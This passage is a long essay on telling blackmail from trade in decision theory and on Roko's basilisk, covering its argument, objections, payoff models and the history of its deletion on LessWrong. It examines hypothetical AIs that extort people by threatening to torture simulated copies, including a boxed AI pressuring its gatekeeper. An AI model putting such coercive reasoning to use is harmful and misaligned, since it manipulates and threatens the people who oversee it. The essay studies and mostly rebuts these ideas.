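In both rows, the farmer chooses between ending up with 90 cattle and ending up with 40. Changing the baseline from 40 to 100 turns the chieftain's offer into a threat. The baseline is also open to dispute. If the chieftain's men have raided the valley every year for a century, he could say that a raid is what normally happens there, and that he is offering not to raid in exchange for 10 cattle.

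Nesov's difficulty was that once you face the choice, the default is no longer available. The farmer in the second row can't keep all 100 cattle, so it isn't clear why that number should matter to him. But if he ignores it, somebody who merely refrains from harming him seems to be doing him a favor, as in Nesov's example of "a charitable gift of not blowing up your car".

He suggested that "blackmail" might be the feeling you have when your mind advises you not to cooperate, for reasons it reached by processes you don't understand, rather than a basic notion of decision theory. In that case, telling someone to ignore blackmail leaves most of the problem to that person's intuition, and nobody had explained how to give an AI the same intuition.

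One commenter proposed defining the default as what the other person would do if he thought you couldn't respond to incentives. Suppose a man demands $1,000 to save a drowning child. If he would otherwise have saved the child for nothing, this is blackmail, but if he would have walked past, it is a trade. The commenter noticed that this definition awkwardly gives a blackmailer an incentive to make himself sadistic, so that his threats will look like offers. Another commenter thought the demand was extortion either way, because a person should save the child. That matches ordinary usage better, but an AI would have to settle what people owe one another before it could apply the rule.

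Other replies looked at what happens before anyone makes a proposal. People who expect you to give in to blackmail will dig up dirt on you, while people who expect you to trade will acquire things you want. You would like traders to choose you, but not blackmailers. This seems to be the best explanation of why the default matters even when it is no longer available.

### The Baron, the vase and the winged sandal

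In *Duller blackmail definitions*, Armstrong (2013) looked for a definition of blackmail that didn't need a default. Suppose I commit to doing X unless you do Y. I wouldn't do X if I knew you would never do Y, and you would prefer that I hadn't made the commitment. Is this blackmail?

In a longer, comic version of the post, the Baron orders an acolyte to publish his love letters from the Countess unless she gives him her priceless vase. This fits the definition and is clearly blackmail. (It also goes wrong, because a servant breaks the vase and the acolyte has to publish the letters anyway.)

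The Countess then acquires the left winged sandal of the god Hermes, which is nearly worthless without the right one. The Baron has no use for sandals but plans to buy the right one and sell it to her at an inflated price, which also fits the definition. He then discovers that he already owns the right sandal and cancels an order to give it to charity, and this fits too. Finally, having spent 19.98 pieces of silver on a replacement, he commits to accepting no less than 20. He would rather sell for 19.99 than not sell at all, and she would prefer him not to have committed, so he counts as a blackmailer under the definition even though he wants to cover his costs.

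Richard Kennaway, a commenter, proposed that a threat leaves you worse off than if nobody had approached you, whether or not you give in, while an offer you reject leaves you where you were. This works for the vase and the sandal, but it again depends on a default. Armstrong replied that you could describe the same taxes as the price of police protection against criminals, or as what you pay to stop the police from wrecking your shop. Paying and not paying may have the same outcomes under both descriptions, with only the default changed.

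Kennaway thought the baseline was an objective fact, the state of things before the negotiation. Nesov asked about a landslide already heading for your house when the negotiation begins, so that things are getting worse for unrelated reasons. The billion tortured beings are a bigger problem for Kennaway's version because they are already suffering when the AI makes its offer. An extortionist could therefore pass the test by starting the torture before negotiating.

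Oscar Cunningham argued that blackmail and trade both involve dividing a gain. If a seller values an object at £9 and a buyer values it at £1,000, they have £991 to divide. In Armstrong's original example, the Baron and the Countess each lose 100 if he reveals the affair, so by keeping quiet they have 200 to divide. The obvious division is for him to say nothing and ask for nothing, so that each keeps 100. Game theorists call this a Schelling point, a solution that people can settle on without discussion because it stands out. When the Baron demands 10 in hush money, he is asking for 110 and leaving her 90, which feels like blackmail because he wants more than the obvious share.

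Nesov was satisfied with the similar suggestion that people call something blackmail when they have decided to reject an unfair division. But this definition depends on a theory of fair division. Armstrong imagined someone who owns a bauble that can save your civilization and demands 99.9% of everything your civilization is worth. Yudkowsky said this was a problem of dividing the gains from trade, for which nobody had a general solution.

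### Would he do it to a rock?

Armstrong collected more cases in *Semi open thread blackmail*. In one, a carmaker agrees to build a car for £100, and the contract doesn't mention its color. Black paint costs £1 and green paint costs £150, and the buyer much prefers black. The carmaker commits to painting the car green, at a huge loss, unless the buyer pays him another £10.

A reader called this blackmail because the carmaker would have no motive to use green paint if the buyer were a rock. Armstrong asked about a rock that automatically offers £10 when threatened. To rule out such a rock, you have to specify how an unresponsive buyer behaves, which he thought was much the same as specifying the default.

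In another of the thread's cases, a tabloid has offered the Baron $100,000 for his letters, and he offers them to the Countess for $50,000. Most people would call this blackmail, but he would sell the letters to the tabloid even if she were a rock. The commenter who raised the case thought it might be better for game theory not to count it as blackmail. The Countess can deter a blackmailer who would lose money by publishing if she commits to refusing, but this Baron profits when she refuses. An agent choosing a policy needs to know whether refusing will deter anyone, so the rock test may be more useful to it than the ordinary meaning of "blackmail".

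The test can also fail when other people are watching. In a later post, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong considers an extortionist with twenty victims. The extortionist may want one of them to resist, because burning down that person's shop keeps the other nineteen paying. He would therefore threaten someone he knew would never pay. Under the rock test, this wouldn't count as blackmail, but for Armstrong this willingness is what distinguishes extortion from "brinksmanship", his term for threatening to blow up a deal. A negotiator who blows up one deal gets fewer and worse offers from others. Armstrong conceded that his terms didn't fully match ordinary usage, and a reader who couldn't find a clear distinction in his examples asked for more rigorous definitions.

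### Conditions for extortion, and disputes about the default

By the time of *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong had accepted that he needed a default. Under his conditions there, the threatener does best if the victim surrenders, but surrendering leaves the victim worse off than the default. Carrying out the threat leaves both of them worse off than the default, and the threatener would rather back down than carry it out.

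The remaining difficulty is agreeing on the default. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviets thought that a country could put missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Armstrong also imagined two people, one with food and one with water, who will both die if they don't trade. It is hard to say whether their deaths are the default, since neither would let that happen. He thought that agreeing on a default mattered more than finding the right one, because people can adjust once they know what it is.

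A commenter on that post suggested using reputation to tell them apart, since you are better off if extortionists know that you won't respond to them and traders know that you will. This gives the right answer for the billion beings, since a reputation for refusing would deter an extortionist but not a sadist. But it doesn't obviously separate extortion from hard bargaining, because you may also be better off with a reputation for refusing sellers who demand 90% of the gains from a trade. Armstrong liked a related proposal from the same commenter, which defined the default as what would happen if the other party thought no deal was possible, but he warned that it could be hard to evaluate honestly.

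No definition distinguishing blackmail from trade appears to have won general acceptance by 2026. *Factors of extortion scenarios* agrees with Cunningham that extortion and bargaining over the gains from trade have the same payoff structure, and considers other factors that might distinguish them, such as what a threat signals to other people.

Legal scholars have a similar problem, which *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012) describes as a conflict between intuition and reasoned reflection. It can be lawful to reveal a celebrity's secret and lawful to sell information, yet most people think it should be a crime to demand money for keeping quiet. *Blackmail, Subjectivity and Culpability* discusses the view that in every wrongful case the blackmailer threatens to do something impermissible. This view may require that the blackmailer's intention to do harm can make the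 threatened act impermissible, which critics dispute. The commenter who imagined the billion beings also relied on intentions, but only to judge whether refusing would have prevented the torture.

### Whether caring about people makes an AI easier to extort

Wei Dai saw Armstrong's story as an example of a more general problem. An unfriendly AI can extort a Friendly AI by threatening to torture simulations of beings the Friendly AI cares about, but he thought nobody could do the same to a paperclip maximizer.

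One reply was that a paperclip maximizer could face threats to destroy paperclips, and that a wise one would ignore them and listen to offers to make new ones. Someone objected that creating a paperclip and then melting it leaves the maximizer no worse off than before, so to harm it you would have to invade its territory, whereas it can torture simulations without leaving its own. A commenter writing as a paperclip maximizer protested that the threat was to melt existing paperclips, and added that it would be little comfort that some had been made only to be melted.

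The answer depends on what the machine values. If it cares only about the number of paperclips at the end of the universe, it can recycle the metal and loses only some energy. If it values each paperclip for every second it exists, it gains even from paperclips somebody plans to melt. One commenter suggested that it might then pretend to panic, so that the blackmailer would make a billion times as many. Threatening its existing paperclips could still work, but only if the blackmailer can reach them.

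Wei Dai seems to have been right about threats that need no access to anything the victim has. If simulated people can suffer, anyone with enough computing power can create new suffering, and a Friendly AI would mind that wherever it happened. The AI is vulnerable because it wants to prevent something that others can easily produce. A machine that wanted as few paperclips as possible would be vulnerable too, since anyone with some wire could threaten to make more.

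A Friendly AI is easier to threaten than a paperclip maximizer, but it can also adopt a policy of refusing to give in. Its mistakes may do it more harm, though. Under the break-even rule for Mechanical Blackmail, a victim should refuse only if the chance that a refuser faces the threat anyway is below *P*/*D*, where *P* is the loss from giving in and *D* is the threatened harm. If the loss is 1 and the harm is 10, that chance has to be below 10%, but if the blackmailer can easily raise the harm to 1,000 by simulating more victims, it has to be below 0.1%.

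## Roko's basilisk: a threat from an AI that does not yet exist

Wei Dai worried that an unfriendly AI could extort a Friendly one, while Roko worried that the Friendly AI would extort the people trying to bring it into existence. The AI in his argument doesn't exist yet, so it can't send anyone a message, and the people it threatens have to work out the threat for themselves.

### The altruist's burden

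The argument grew out of a complaint about how charity affects donors. On 22 July 2010, Roko posted *Public Choice and the Altruist’s Burden* on LessWrong. He argued that giving away a lot of money helps billions of people by a tiny amount each at the expense of a few, such as the donor's friends, children and potential partners, and that those few notice and retaliate while the billions ignore the donor.

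Roko thought this was especially hard on people working to reduce existential risks (threats to humanity's survival, such as unfriendly AI), because their cause also made them look weird. He wrote that someone vitally important to the movement had a partner who pressed them to do less for it, and that his own family relationships had suffered. He believed the socially optimal amount for a Westerner to give was almost everything, but he knew of nobody who had given 99.5% of their disposable income to any charity.

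Some commenters thought Roko should find friends who admired charity. Another asked whether he had invented a way to spend all his money to get Friendly AI faster, and admitted that this was a dig at SIAI. This commenter didn't think mathematical breakthroughs were limited by money. Wei Dai replied that money tends to help get anything done, and that he couldn't see why Friendly AI would be an exception. This dispute is relevant to the threat Roko described the next day, because an AI would have no reason to extort donations that wouldn't have helped it.

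### The post of 23 July

Roko called his next post "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The trick relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which everything that could happen does happen in some branch of reality. RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, explains it with a lottery ticket in its article *Roko's basilisk*. If you buy a ticket, some version of you will win. If you have firmly committed to giving all your winnings to AI research, that version will donate an enormous sum, while the others lose only the price of the ticket and keep their friends. A commenter asked Roko if he was actually doing this, and he answered "sure".

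The trick was supposed to satisfy both the future AI and the donor's family, but it's hard to see why the AI would accept it. Suppose a $1 ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of paying $50 million. Averaged over the branches, it raises 50 cents for research, half of what the buyer could have given directly. An AI that wanted all of someone's $20,000 disposable income would be unlikely to accept 50 cents. The trick makes more sense if one very large donation does much more good than the same money split into many small ones, perhaps because a billionaire could pay for the whole project alone.

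The post also discussed acausal trade with unfriendly AIs in other branches. In an acausal trade, two parties do each other favors because each predicts the other, without ever communicating. For instance, a Friendly AI might make some paperclips because it predicts that a paperclip maximizer in another branch would spare some humans in return.

The post became famous for its warning about what LessWrong writers called a positive singularity, in which AI rapidly improves itself to superintelligence and things turn out well. Roko wrote that the resulting AI might have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks but gave less than 100% of their disposable incomes to the cause. This would give people an incentive to donate more, making the good outcome more likely. People who had ignored the problem would enjoy a world of "fun and plenty", but the same world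 might be a living hell for many of those who had worked on it, "say, the least generous half".

You could give more to avoid the punishment, but Roko thought this would make the AI even more likely to punish you, because you would have shown that you respond to such threats. The argument is named after the basilisk, a legendary creature that kills with a glance, because merely hearing it was supposed to put you in danger. A commenter on the post compared the argument to David Langford's story "BLIT" (1988), in which looking at a certain kind of image is fatal.

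Roko called the punishment unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". RationalWiki bases its reconstruction of the reasoning on the roughly 150,000 people who die every day that the AI doesn't exist. If the threat raised enough money to bring the AI forward by one day, and each person saved lived another 40 years, it would save 6 million years of life. If the AI had to punish 500 people for 100 years each because they still gave too little, it would inflict 50,000 years of punishment. Someone who only compares totals would approve unless a year of punishment was worse than losing 120 years of life.

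But Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that pursued CEV in this way, because it would harm the people it was meant to serve. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would make people storm SIAI's gates with pitchforks rather than donate, Roko said he was on the mob's side. He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that ruled out "negative incentives" for people who reduce existential risks. On 24 July he asked for a public promise on CEV's behalf not to use them in this case.

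### The donors or copies of the donors

In the passage where Roko states the threat, the people who suffer are the donors themselves, who are still alive when the AI arrives. The passage doesn't mention simulated copies. That donors would live to see the AI wasn't a strange assumption on LessWrong, where one commenter put AI about thirty years away.

RationalWiki paraphrases Roko's post as saying that the AI might simulate the donors to predict what they would do, then punish the simulations to influence the originals. It also says that Roko didn't use Armstrong's argument that you might already be the simulation.

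Retellings made the copies central. In the blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), the AI threatens to clone you and torture your clone. In his book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, the journalist Tom Chivers describes a threat to torture "a perfect copy of your mind" for billions of subjective years. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) reproduces the passage. The demand has also changed. Roko's AI wanted money from people who already knew about existential risks, whereas in Chivers's version it wants you to work to create it as fast as possible.

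The copies make it possible to threaten people who will die before the AI exists. RationalWiki objects that the AI would need an enormous amount of data about each dead person, and that most of it would be lost for good. This objection seems strong against a perfect copy of someone who died a century earlier, but weaker if the person's brain was frozen.

A dead donor also has to regard harm to the copy as harm to himself. Chivers explains that a perfect copy of your mind would essentially be you, so creating it amounts to bringing you back to life. West Coast Stat Views finds this absurd. It grants that a simulated character might be sentient, and that this is unsettling, but says it shouldn't matter much that the character has your name.

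Dave's fear in Armstrong's story was different, because he couldn't tell whether he was a copy at that moment. If a copy made decades later woke up in a torture chamber knowing the date, a donor in 2010 could be sure he wasn't that copy. To fear the torture as his own, the donor would have to believe that he could survive his death by being copied, which is a claim about personal identity and doesn't follow from Elga's indifference principle.

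RationalWiki says that the argument becomes meaningless for anyone who rejects the idea that a simulated copy of you is you, because you don't feel what the copy feels. This goes too far, since the AI could directly punish donors who live to see it. The others may still care about the copies as separate people, and many of them probably would, since Roko was writing about altruists.

### Alice and Bob

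LessWrong writers explain the mechanism with an agent, Alice, and a later agent, Bob. Bob wants Alice to leave him a large sum of money. He can't contact her, but she has his exact source code and knows for certain that he will exist.

Alice can therefore predict what Bob will do if he finds that she has left him nothing. If she predicts that he'll do something she hates, she has learned what she would have learned from a threatening letter. If she also predicts that he'll do something she likes when she has paid, she knows his complete terms without his sending a message.

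Suppose Bob follows CDT. By the time he exists, the money is either there or it isn't. Punishing Alice would cost him something and couldn't change what she did, so he won't do it. Alice sees this in his code and keeps her money. Bob would have been better off if he had committed himself before she decided, but he wasn't there to do it. (Somebody who was alive at the time could have promised to build a vengeful Bob, but that would be an ordinary threat by the builder, and Alice could hear about it in the ordinary way.)

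If Bob follows TDT, he chooses as if he were also setting Alice's prediction of him. If he would punish her for not paying, she will have predicted this and perhaps paid. If he would leave her alone, she will have predicted that and kept her money. Bob therefore seems to have a reason to punish. The same reasoning leads a follower of TDT to cooperate with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

The situation is like Newcomb's problem with Alice as the predictor. She has already filled Bob's box or left it empty, depending on what she expected him to do. But when Bob chooses, he already knows whether she paid. A TDT agent that has lost the toss in counterfactual mugging refuses to pay, and a TDT Bob who found no money might likewise see nothing to gain from punishing Alice. Roko's case is clearer under UDT, because a UDT Bob would still follow the policy that looked best beforehand.

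### What the argument has to assume

For the threat to work on people who died before the AI arrived, all six of the premises below have to hold. The last is unnecessary for people who are still alive. Armstrong's boxed AI could manage with fewer:

| Premise of Roko's argument | Did the boxed AI need it? |
|---|---|
| The AI will exist | No. Dave is already talking to it. |
| Its victims can predict it in detail | No. It tells Dave what it will do, though he still has to believe it. |
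| Whether it punishes them depends on what they choose | Yes |
| They would give in | Yes |
| Carrying out the punishment serves its goals | Yes, unless Dave already knows that it keeps its word |
| Harm to a later copy counts as harm to the victim | No. Dave may care about the copies as other people, or fear that he is one now. |

A few months after the post, Roko wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas, and put the chance of the harm at about 1 in 500. If the six premises were independent, each would have to be about 35% likely to give that figure. Several look much less likely than that, as the objections below show.

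Roko's argument assumes that the AI will exist, but its potential victims partly control whether it does. Dave, by contrast, can't undo the existence of the AI in front of him. If everybody who understood Roko's argument refused to fund the AI he described, it might never exist, and then it couldn't punish anyone. One donor can't count on all the others to refuse, so he still has an individual reason to pay. But the donors as a group could avoid the threat by refusing, which is what Roko recommended.

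### No motive after the fact

Most LessWrong users who replied to Roko rejected the argument, mainly objecting that the AI would have no reason to carry out the punishment. Once the AI exists, torturing donors cannot change what they already gave, and it wastes resources. West Coast Stat Views dismisses the whole idea on similar grounds, since nothing the AI does could influence past events.

Explaining his view of the basilisk on Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle, but he thought it wasn't enough by itself. CDT supports the objection, but it also implies that two rational agents will always defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which makes many decision theorists uncomfortable. If someone rejects that conclusion because the players' choices are connected without one causing the other, the same connection might give Bob a reason to punish Alice. So the objection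 works against an AI that follows CDT, and someone who favors TDT or UDT needs a different one.

### Bluffing is cheaper

Yudkowsky next objected that a blackmailing AI would much prefer to have people believe in the punishment without having to carry it out. He compared this to a prisoner's dilemma player who convinces the other to cooperate and then defects. In the basilisk, defecting means torturing nobody and letting people go on believing the threat.

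A simple model shows when this objection succeeds. Let *a* be the probability that Alice pays if Bob really is the kind of agent who would punish her, and *b* the probability that she pays if he isn't. Bob gains *G* if she pays, and punishing her costs him *c*. A policy of punishing is worth *aG* − (1 − *a*)*c* to him. A policy of never punishing is worth *bG*, since Alice may pay out of a mistaken fear. He does better to be a punisher only if

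(*a* − *b*) × *G* > (1 − *a*) × *c*.

Suppose her payment is worth 100 units to Bob:

| Alice | *a* | *b* | *c* | What Bob gains by being a punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads his code perfectly and gives in to threats | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Pays half the time, whatever Bob is like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Is very slightly more likely to pay a real punisher | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The same, but punishing her costs Bob much more | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1,000 | −499 |
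| Never pays | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Alice's fear doesn't matter by itself. If she is equally likely to pay a punisher and a bluffer, *a* − *b* is zero and Bob should bluff. Some commenters on Roko's post complained that reading it had made the AI more likely to punish them. Reading it may well have made them more afraid, but that would raise *a* and *b* together. Reading the post would put them in greater danger only if it also helped them distinguish an AI that would really punish them from one that wouldn't.

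### Does anybody know enough to be blackmailed?

Alice has Bob's exact source code, but no human has anything like this for a future superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that "literally nobody on Earth", including him, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried.

This is probably the best objection to the basilisk as a threat to real people, but the third row of the table is a reason for some caution. If punishment uses almost none of the AI's resources, the AI needs only a small connection between what it would do and what Alice expects, and that connection might exist even if she hasn't read its code. If superintelligent AIs really do punish people for reasons that a careful thinker could discover, such a thinker may be slightly more likely to expect punishment than if they didn't. Nobody knows whether this effect would ever be large enough to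 matter.

Yudkowsky replied to Roko's post, partly in capital letters, before deleting it. He told Roko not to think in "sufficient detail" about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because only that would give them a motive to carry out the threat. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about them that way knew the necessary details, and he wasn't sure that he did himself.

In 2014 he distinguished cooperation from blackmail. Two AIs that both want to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma have a reason to learn about each other, and might learn enough to trust each other. A potential blackmail victim has a reason not to learn about the blackmailer, because modeling it accurately would only give the blackmailer a reason to carry out its threat. Alice, the potential victim, is therefore better off not looking at Bob's code, even if somebody offers it to her. Wei Dai had made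 a similar point about Dave, who could refuse to inspect the boxed AI's proof of its commitment.

The AI's builders are likely to know the most about its code, and they can also change it. Yudkowsky said that if he ever expected a design to torture people who hadn't helped create it, "I would just build a different AI instead". Someone who knew the code but couldn't change it, such as an outside donor who had somehow obtained a copy, would have a harder time escaping the threat.

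Yudkowsky was reluctant to write his 2014 explanation because he worried that describing an obstacle to the basilisk might help somebody find a way around it. He said there were other obstacles he wasn't discussing, so nobody else can assess his full case against the basilisk.

### A policy of refusing

Alice can also refuse. Yudkowsky's reply to Roko described an "obvious equilibrium" in which people engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail. If Bob knows that Alice will never give in, punishing her only leaves him worse off, as in the last row of the table.

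The policy is especially easy to follow here because the blackmailer can't apply any pressure. Alice can refuse by thinking about something else, while Dave has to refuse an AI that is talking to him and perhaps changing its message to suit him.

But her safety depends on Bob knowing, or at least caring, which people would have refused. Suppose 10% of potential donors would pay if they expected punishment and 90% would refuse regardless. Bob gains 100 units from each person who pays and loses 1 unit for each person he punishes. A policy of punishing every non-payer then brings him 10 − 0.9 = 9.1 units per person on average. Sparing those who would refuse regardless would raise this to 10, but he may not be able to identify them, particularly if they died long ago. If he can't, he can still gain from a policy of punishing every non-payer, even if only a few people give in.

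Yudkowsky suggested that a Friendly AI could also remove the motive by canceling out the effects of anyone's giving in to real blackmail. If a frightened donor's money had helped an extortionist, for example, the Friendly AI might use its own resources to undo the advantage. This would reduce *G* to zero, so no superintelligence would have any reason to threaten people in the past. It would work only if the Friendly AI could find out who had given in and why, and was powerful enough to undo the effects.

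Threats might also make people do the opposite of what the AI wants. The commenter who imagined a mob with pitchforks thought that people who believed in the threat would attack SIAI. Roko himself reacted similarly, by arguing against building the AI. If enough people respond that way, making the threat leaves the AI worse off even before it punishes anyone. In 2015 another LessWrong commenter joked that anyone who gave in to the basilisk had been "ripped off". He recommended threatening to build a paperclip maximizer out of spite unless the AI went far out of its way to please him, and offering halfhearted help in return for a vast reward.

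### Would a benevolent AI torture anyone?

The AI in Roko's scenario was supposed to be the good outcome, but Yudkowsky replied that torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values, so an AI that used them wouldn't be Friendly. He later put the probability that a Friendly AI would torture people who hadn't helped create it at about zero.

The objection seems right about CEV as Yudkowsky defined it, because humanity might not, on reflection, want whatever produces the best total. Roko's conclusion follows more easily if the AI adds up everyone's welfare and accepts any suffering that increases the sum. Even then, the AI has to subtract its victims' suffering from that sum. In the fourth row of the table, raising *c* from 1 to 1,000 turns a small gain from punishing into a large loss.

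A defender of Roko could answer that nobody knows what humanity's extrapolated wishes would be. People already approve of some punishments as deterrents. One LessWrong commenter argued that even a correctly programmed Friendly AI would threaten some beings, such as those opposed to CEV, and asked how he could be sure that CEV's supporters didn't favor torturing a few people to ensure its success. This is a reasonable worry about CEV, but it gives no particular reason to expect punishment for donating too little.

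Another commenter thought that if Roko's point was that a utilitarian AI would harm some people for the greater good, he didn't need acausal blackmail to make it. He could have used the trolley problem, in which you can save several people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person. Someone replied that readers of the trolley problem don't usually imagine they might be the person tied to the track.

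A benevolent AI could also offer rewards. Treating generous donors especially well would give people the same kind of incentive without torturing anyone. A threat has one advantage, since it uses no resources if everybody gives in, whereas the AI has to provide rewards when they work. But an AI in control of a whole civilization could reward a few hundred donors with very little of its resources. If it wanted to influence the past at all, it would probably prefer to use rewards, and Roko had asked only for a ban on negative incentives.

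Yudkowsky said later that he had considered the part about CEV obviously wrong and a "red herring", but had thought the whole class of similar scenarios potentially dangerous, including ones with AIs that aren't benevolent. An unfriendly AI wouldn't mind torturing people, so *c* could be small. But its victims would have more reason to refuse than Roko's donors, who stood to lose only their disposable incomes. Victims who gave in would be helping to create something that might kill everyone, themselves included.

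### Other AIs could demand the opposite

Both RationalWiki and *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* compare the argument to Pascal's wager, in which Pascal argued that you should bet on God's existence because you have much to gain if he exists and little to lose if he doesn't. The academic paper *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats thought experiments about the singularity as a form of implicit religion.

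A familiar reply to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and some might punish you for worshipping the wrong one. Similarly, an unfriendly AI might punish people who had given money to its Friendly rival. Another might punish anyone who gave in to blackmail. If these possibilities are equally likely and equally bad, they cancel out, and the threat gives you no reason to donate.

But they probably aren't equally likely. In 2010, SIAI was trying to build an AI guided by something like CEV, and nobody was trying to build one that punished SIAI's donors. Suppose the chance that some AI will punish you for not giving is 1 in a million, and the chance that another will punish you equally for giving is 1 in 2 million. Giving then reduces your total chance of punishment by 1 in 2 million. As in Pascal's mugging, if the punishment is terrible enough, even this small reduction may seem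 worth the donation.

Competing threats do weaken the basilisk in another way, because an AI gains by punishing people only if they would have responded to its threat in particular. If potential donors can imagine several AIs with conflicting demands, and can't tell which will exist, they have no clear instruction to obey. In the model, this brings *a* and *b* closer. The boxed AI avoids the problem because Dave knows which AI is threatening him and what it wants.

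### What nobody has proved

Yudkowsky hoped to prove his equilibrium. In his reply to Roko, he said that people should stay away from distant blackmailers until TDT was better worked out and "we can prove that formally". His paper on TDT put off formally presenting the algorithm, so there was no complete theory on which to base a proof.

He later said with more confidence that his decision theories imply that "rational agents ignore blackmail threats". In the Mechanical Blackmail example, however, an agent that follows FDT pays if the blackmailer threatens refusers by mistake often enough, so whether it refuses depends on which blackmailers it expects to meet.

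Roko's side of the argument is also unproven. TDT and UDT may let Bob carry out an acausal threat by the same methods that let two agents cooperate, but that doesn't mean Alice, running the same theory, would give in. An older version of the Alignment Forum's entry *Roko's basilisk* says it is "not clear that such theories can be blackmailed" and that blackmail would also require a lot of shared information and trust.

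As of 2026, there appears to be no formal proof that TDT or UDT is immune to blackmail in general, or that either gives in to it. If Alice and Bob both run UDT, Alice has to work out what Bob would do if her decision procedure had a different output, and Bob has to do the same for Alice. Neither theory fully specifies how to do that.

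## The deletion of Roko's post and what people came to believe about it

Most LessWrong users who replied to Roko rejected his argument, yet many people outside the forum came to think that its members believed it. Yudkowsky banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years, so outsiders had little to judge by except his reaction.

### The deletion and the ban

In the comments under his post, Roko considered the objection that nobody would take the threat seriously enough to act on it. He replied that one person at SIAI, who wanted to remain anonymous, had worried about it "to the point of having terrible nightmares". Yudkowsky quoted this at the top of an angry reply and called Roko an idiot. He said he was banning the post to avoid giving people nightmares, and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail against anyone foolish enough to think about them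 in detail. He then deleted the post and its comments.

In *dont read this post* (2016), the anthropologist Beth Singler quotes another comment by Yudkowsky, which she says came four hours after Roko's post. He wrote that the original version had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers. He said this would justify the shutdown even if everything in the post was false, as he hoped it was. He banned all further comments on the topic and ended with "KILLTHREAD", a command from SL4, an older mailing list about AI.

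Singler says that the ban stood for over five years, and according to a 2015 LessWrong post, it was no longer in effect. If both are right, it ended in the second half of 2015. The ban didn't stop people from arguing at length about the deletion itself, but Yudkowsky kept deleting comments that repeated the idea.

### The dispute of December 2010

The deletion came up again in December 2010, in the thread about careers in research. One participant had roomed with Roko in Oxford while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research center at the university. When another user asked whether he understood the reasoning behind the deletion, he said he did, because Roko's post relied on "garbled versions" of work he had been doing at FHI. He had discussed that work with Roko while trying to solve some of the harder parts.

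He thought Yudkowsky had meant well and had knowingly accepted bad publicity for SIAI to protect readers. He also thought most people were better off not reading about the idea, because of a small chance of a large harm, though new information could easily change that estimate. But he considered the deletion clearly a mistake, because it had caused more people to read about the idea than if Yudkowsky had done nothing, and he said Yudkowsky recognized this. Another user thought Yudkowsky wished he had privately persuaded Roko to remove the post, not that he had left it up.

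The visiting researcher doubted that LessWrong would ban another topic, leaving aside spam, threats and the like, and offered to bet $500 against $50 that it wouldn't do so in the next 20 months. He could expect to profit only if the chance of another ban was below about 9%. Someone replied that the bet would give people a perverse incentive.

Critics of the ban, in that thread and others, were mainly worried about how it looked. One told Yudkowsky that it made Friendly AI seem like a joke and its leading scholar seem ridiculous, which would make it much harder to interest researchers outside SIAI's circle. Another said that SIAI looked less credible because it took the idea seriously enough to suppress it, and that outsiders found this ridiculous rather than the idea itself. He predicted that every future history of the site would mention the episode.

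Yudkowsky asked one critic whether the critic's theory required several long-standing members to be "really stupid" about something obvious. Another user suggested trusting Yudkowsky on this subject because of his record on others, since explaining his reasons would be harmful if he was right. But someone could defend a mistaken ban the same way. Readers who can't examine the reasoning have to rely on Yudkowsky's general reliability, and a critic replied that experts are often overconfident about questions just outside their field. Predicting how people will react to a ban takes different skills from decision theory.

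A user named waitingforgodel tried to stop the deletions with a threat. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, waitingforgodel reported having precommitted seven weeks earlier to increase existential risk by 0.0001% whenever LessWrong censored a post or comment, which would mean 7,000 expected deaths among the 7 billion people alive. Yudkowsky deleted a post anyway, and waitingforgodel claimed to have carried out the threat 20 minutes later. The method was to send emails, and perhaps make phone calls, promoting a law that would appeal to conservatives but make the first superintelligent AI less likely to be Friendly.

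The 0.0001% figure was the user's own estimate, and there is no evidence that the emails had any effect. But the user did try to carry out a threat that had failed. The emails couldn't restore the deleted post, so at best they could make the next threat more credible. As the title of the post suggests, the user also lost about 100 karma, the forum's score for votes from other readers, because of them.

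### RationalWiki, Slate and the 2015 correction

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to RationalWiki's coverage of LessWrong. The editor described an idea so horrible that merely knowing about it made it more likely to come true, and assured readers that "they really do believe that". The editor inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. The passage grew into a separate article, which became the main public source on the subject while LessWrong's users couldn't discuss it. The 2021 version of *Roko's basilisk* adds that Roko didn't originate the idea, which agrees with what his former roommate had said.

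By June 2014 the story had reached MetaFilter, a general discussion site. The thread *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014) opens with a claim that some LessWrong posters were trying to erase evidence of themselves so that no future AI could reconstruct and torture them. Many commenters compared this to the fear of hell. One thought it strange that people who believed the threat would hide instead of trying to stop anyone from building the AI. Roko had recommended something close to that, but people had left it out when retelling the story.

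Commenters in the same thread mixed up Roko's argument with Armstrong's. When one asked why he should care if an AI tortured a future copy of him, another answered that he couldn't know whether he was the original. A third then pasted in the story of Dave and the boxed AI as an explanation.

In July 2014 Slate published David Auerbach's article about the basilisk, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He argued that it was dangerous only to people who accepted its assumptions and had committed themselves to TDT, but he said at least some LessWrong members had. He also quoted a friend's suggestion that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism". The webcomic xkcd also mentioned the basilisk that year.

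The 2015 LessWrong post that announced the end of the ban also tried to correct these accounts. It pointed out that anyone with a few karma points could publish on LessWrong, so the fact that Roko's argument appeared there didn't mean other members agreed with it. It also criticized Auerbach for never establishing how many did.

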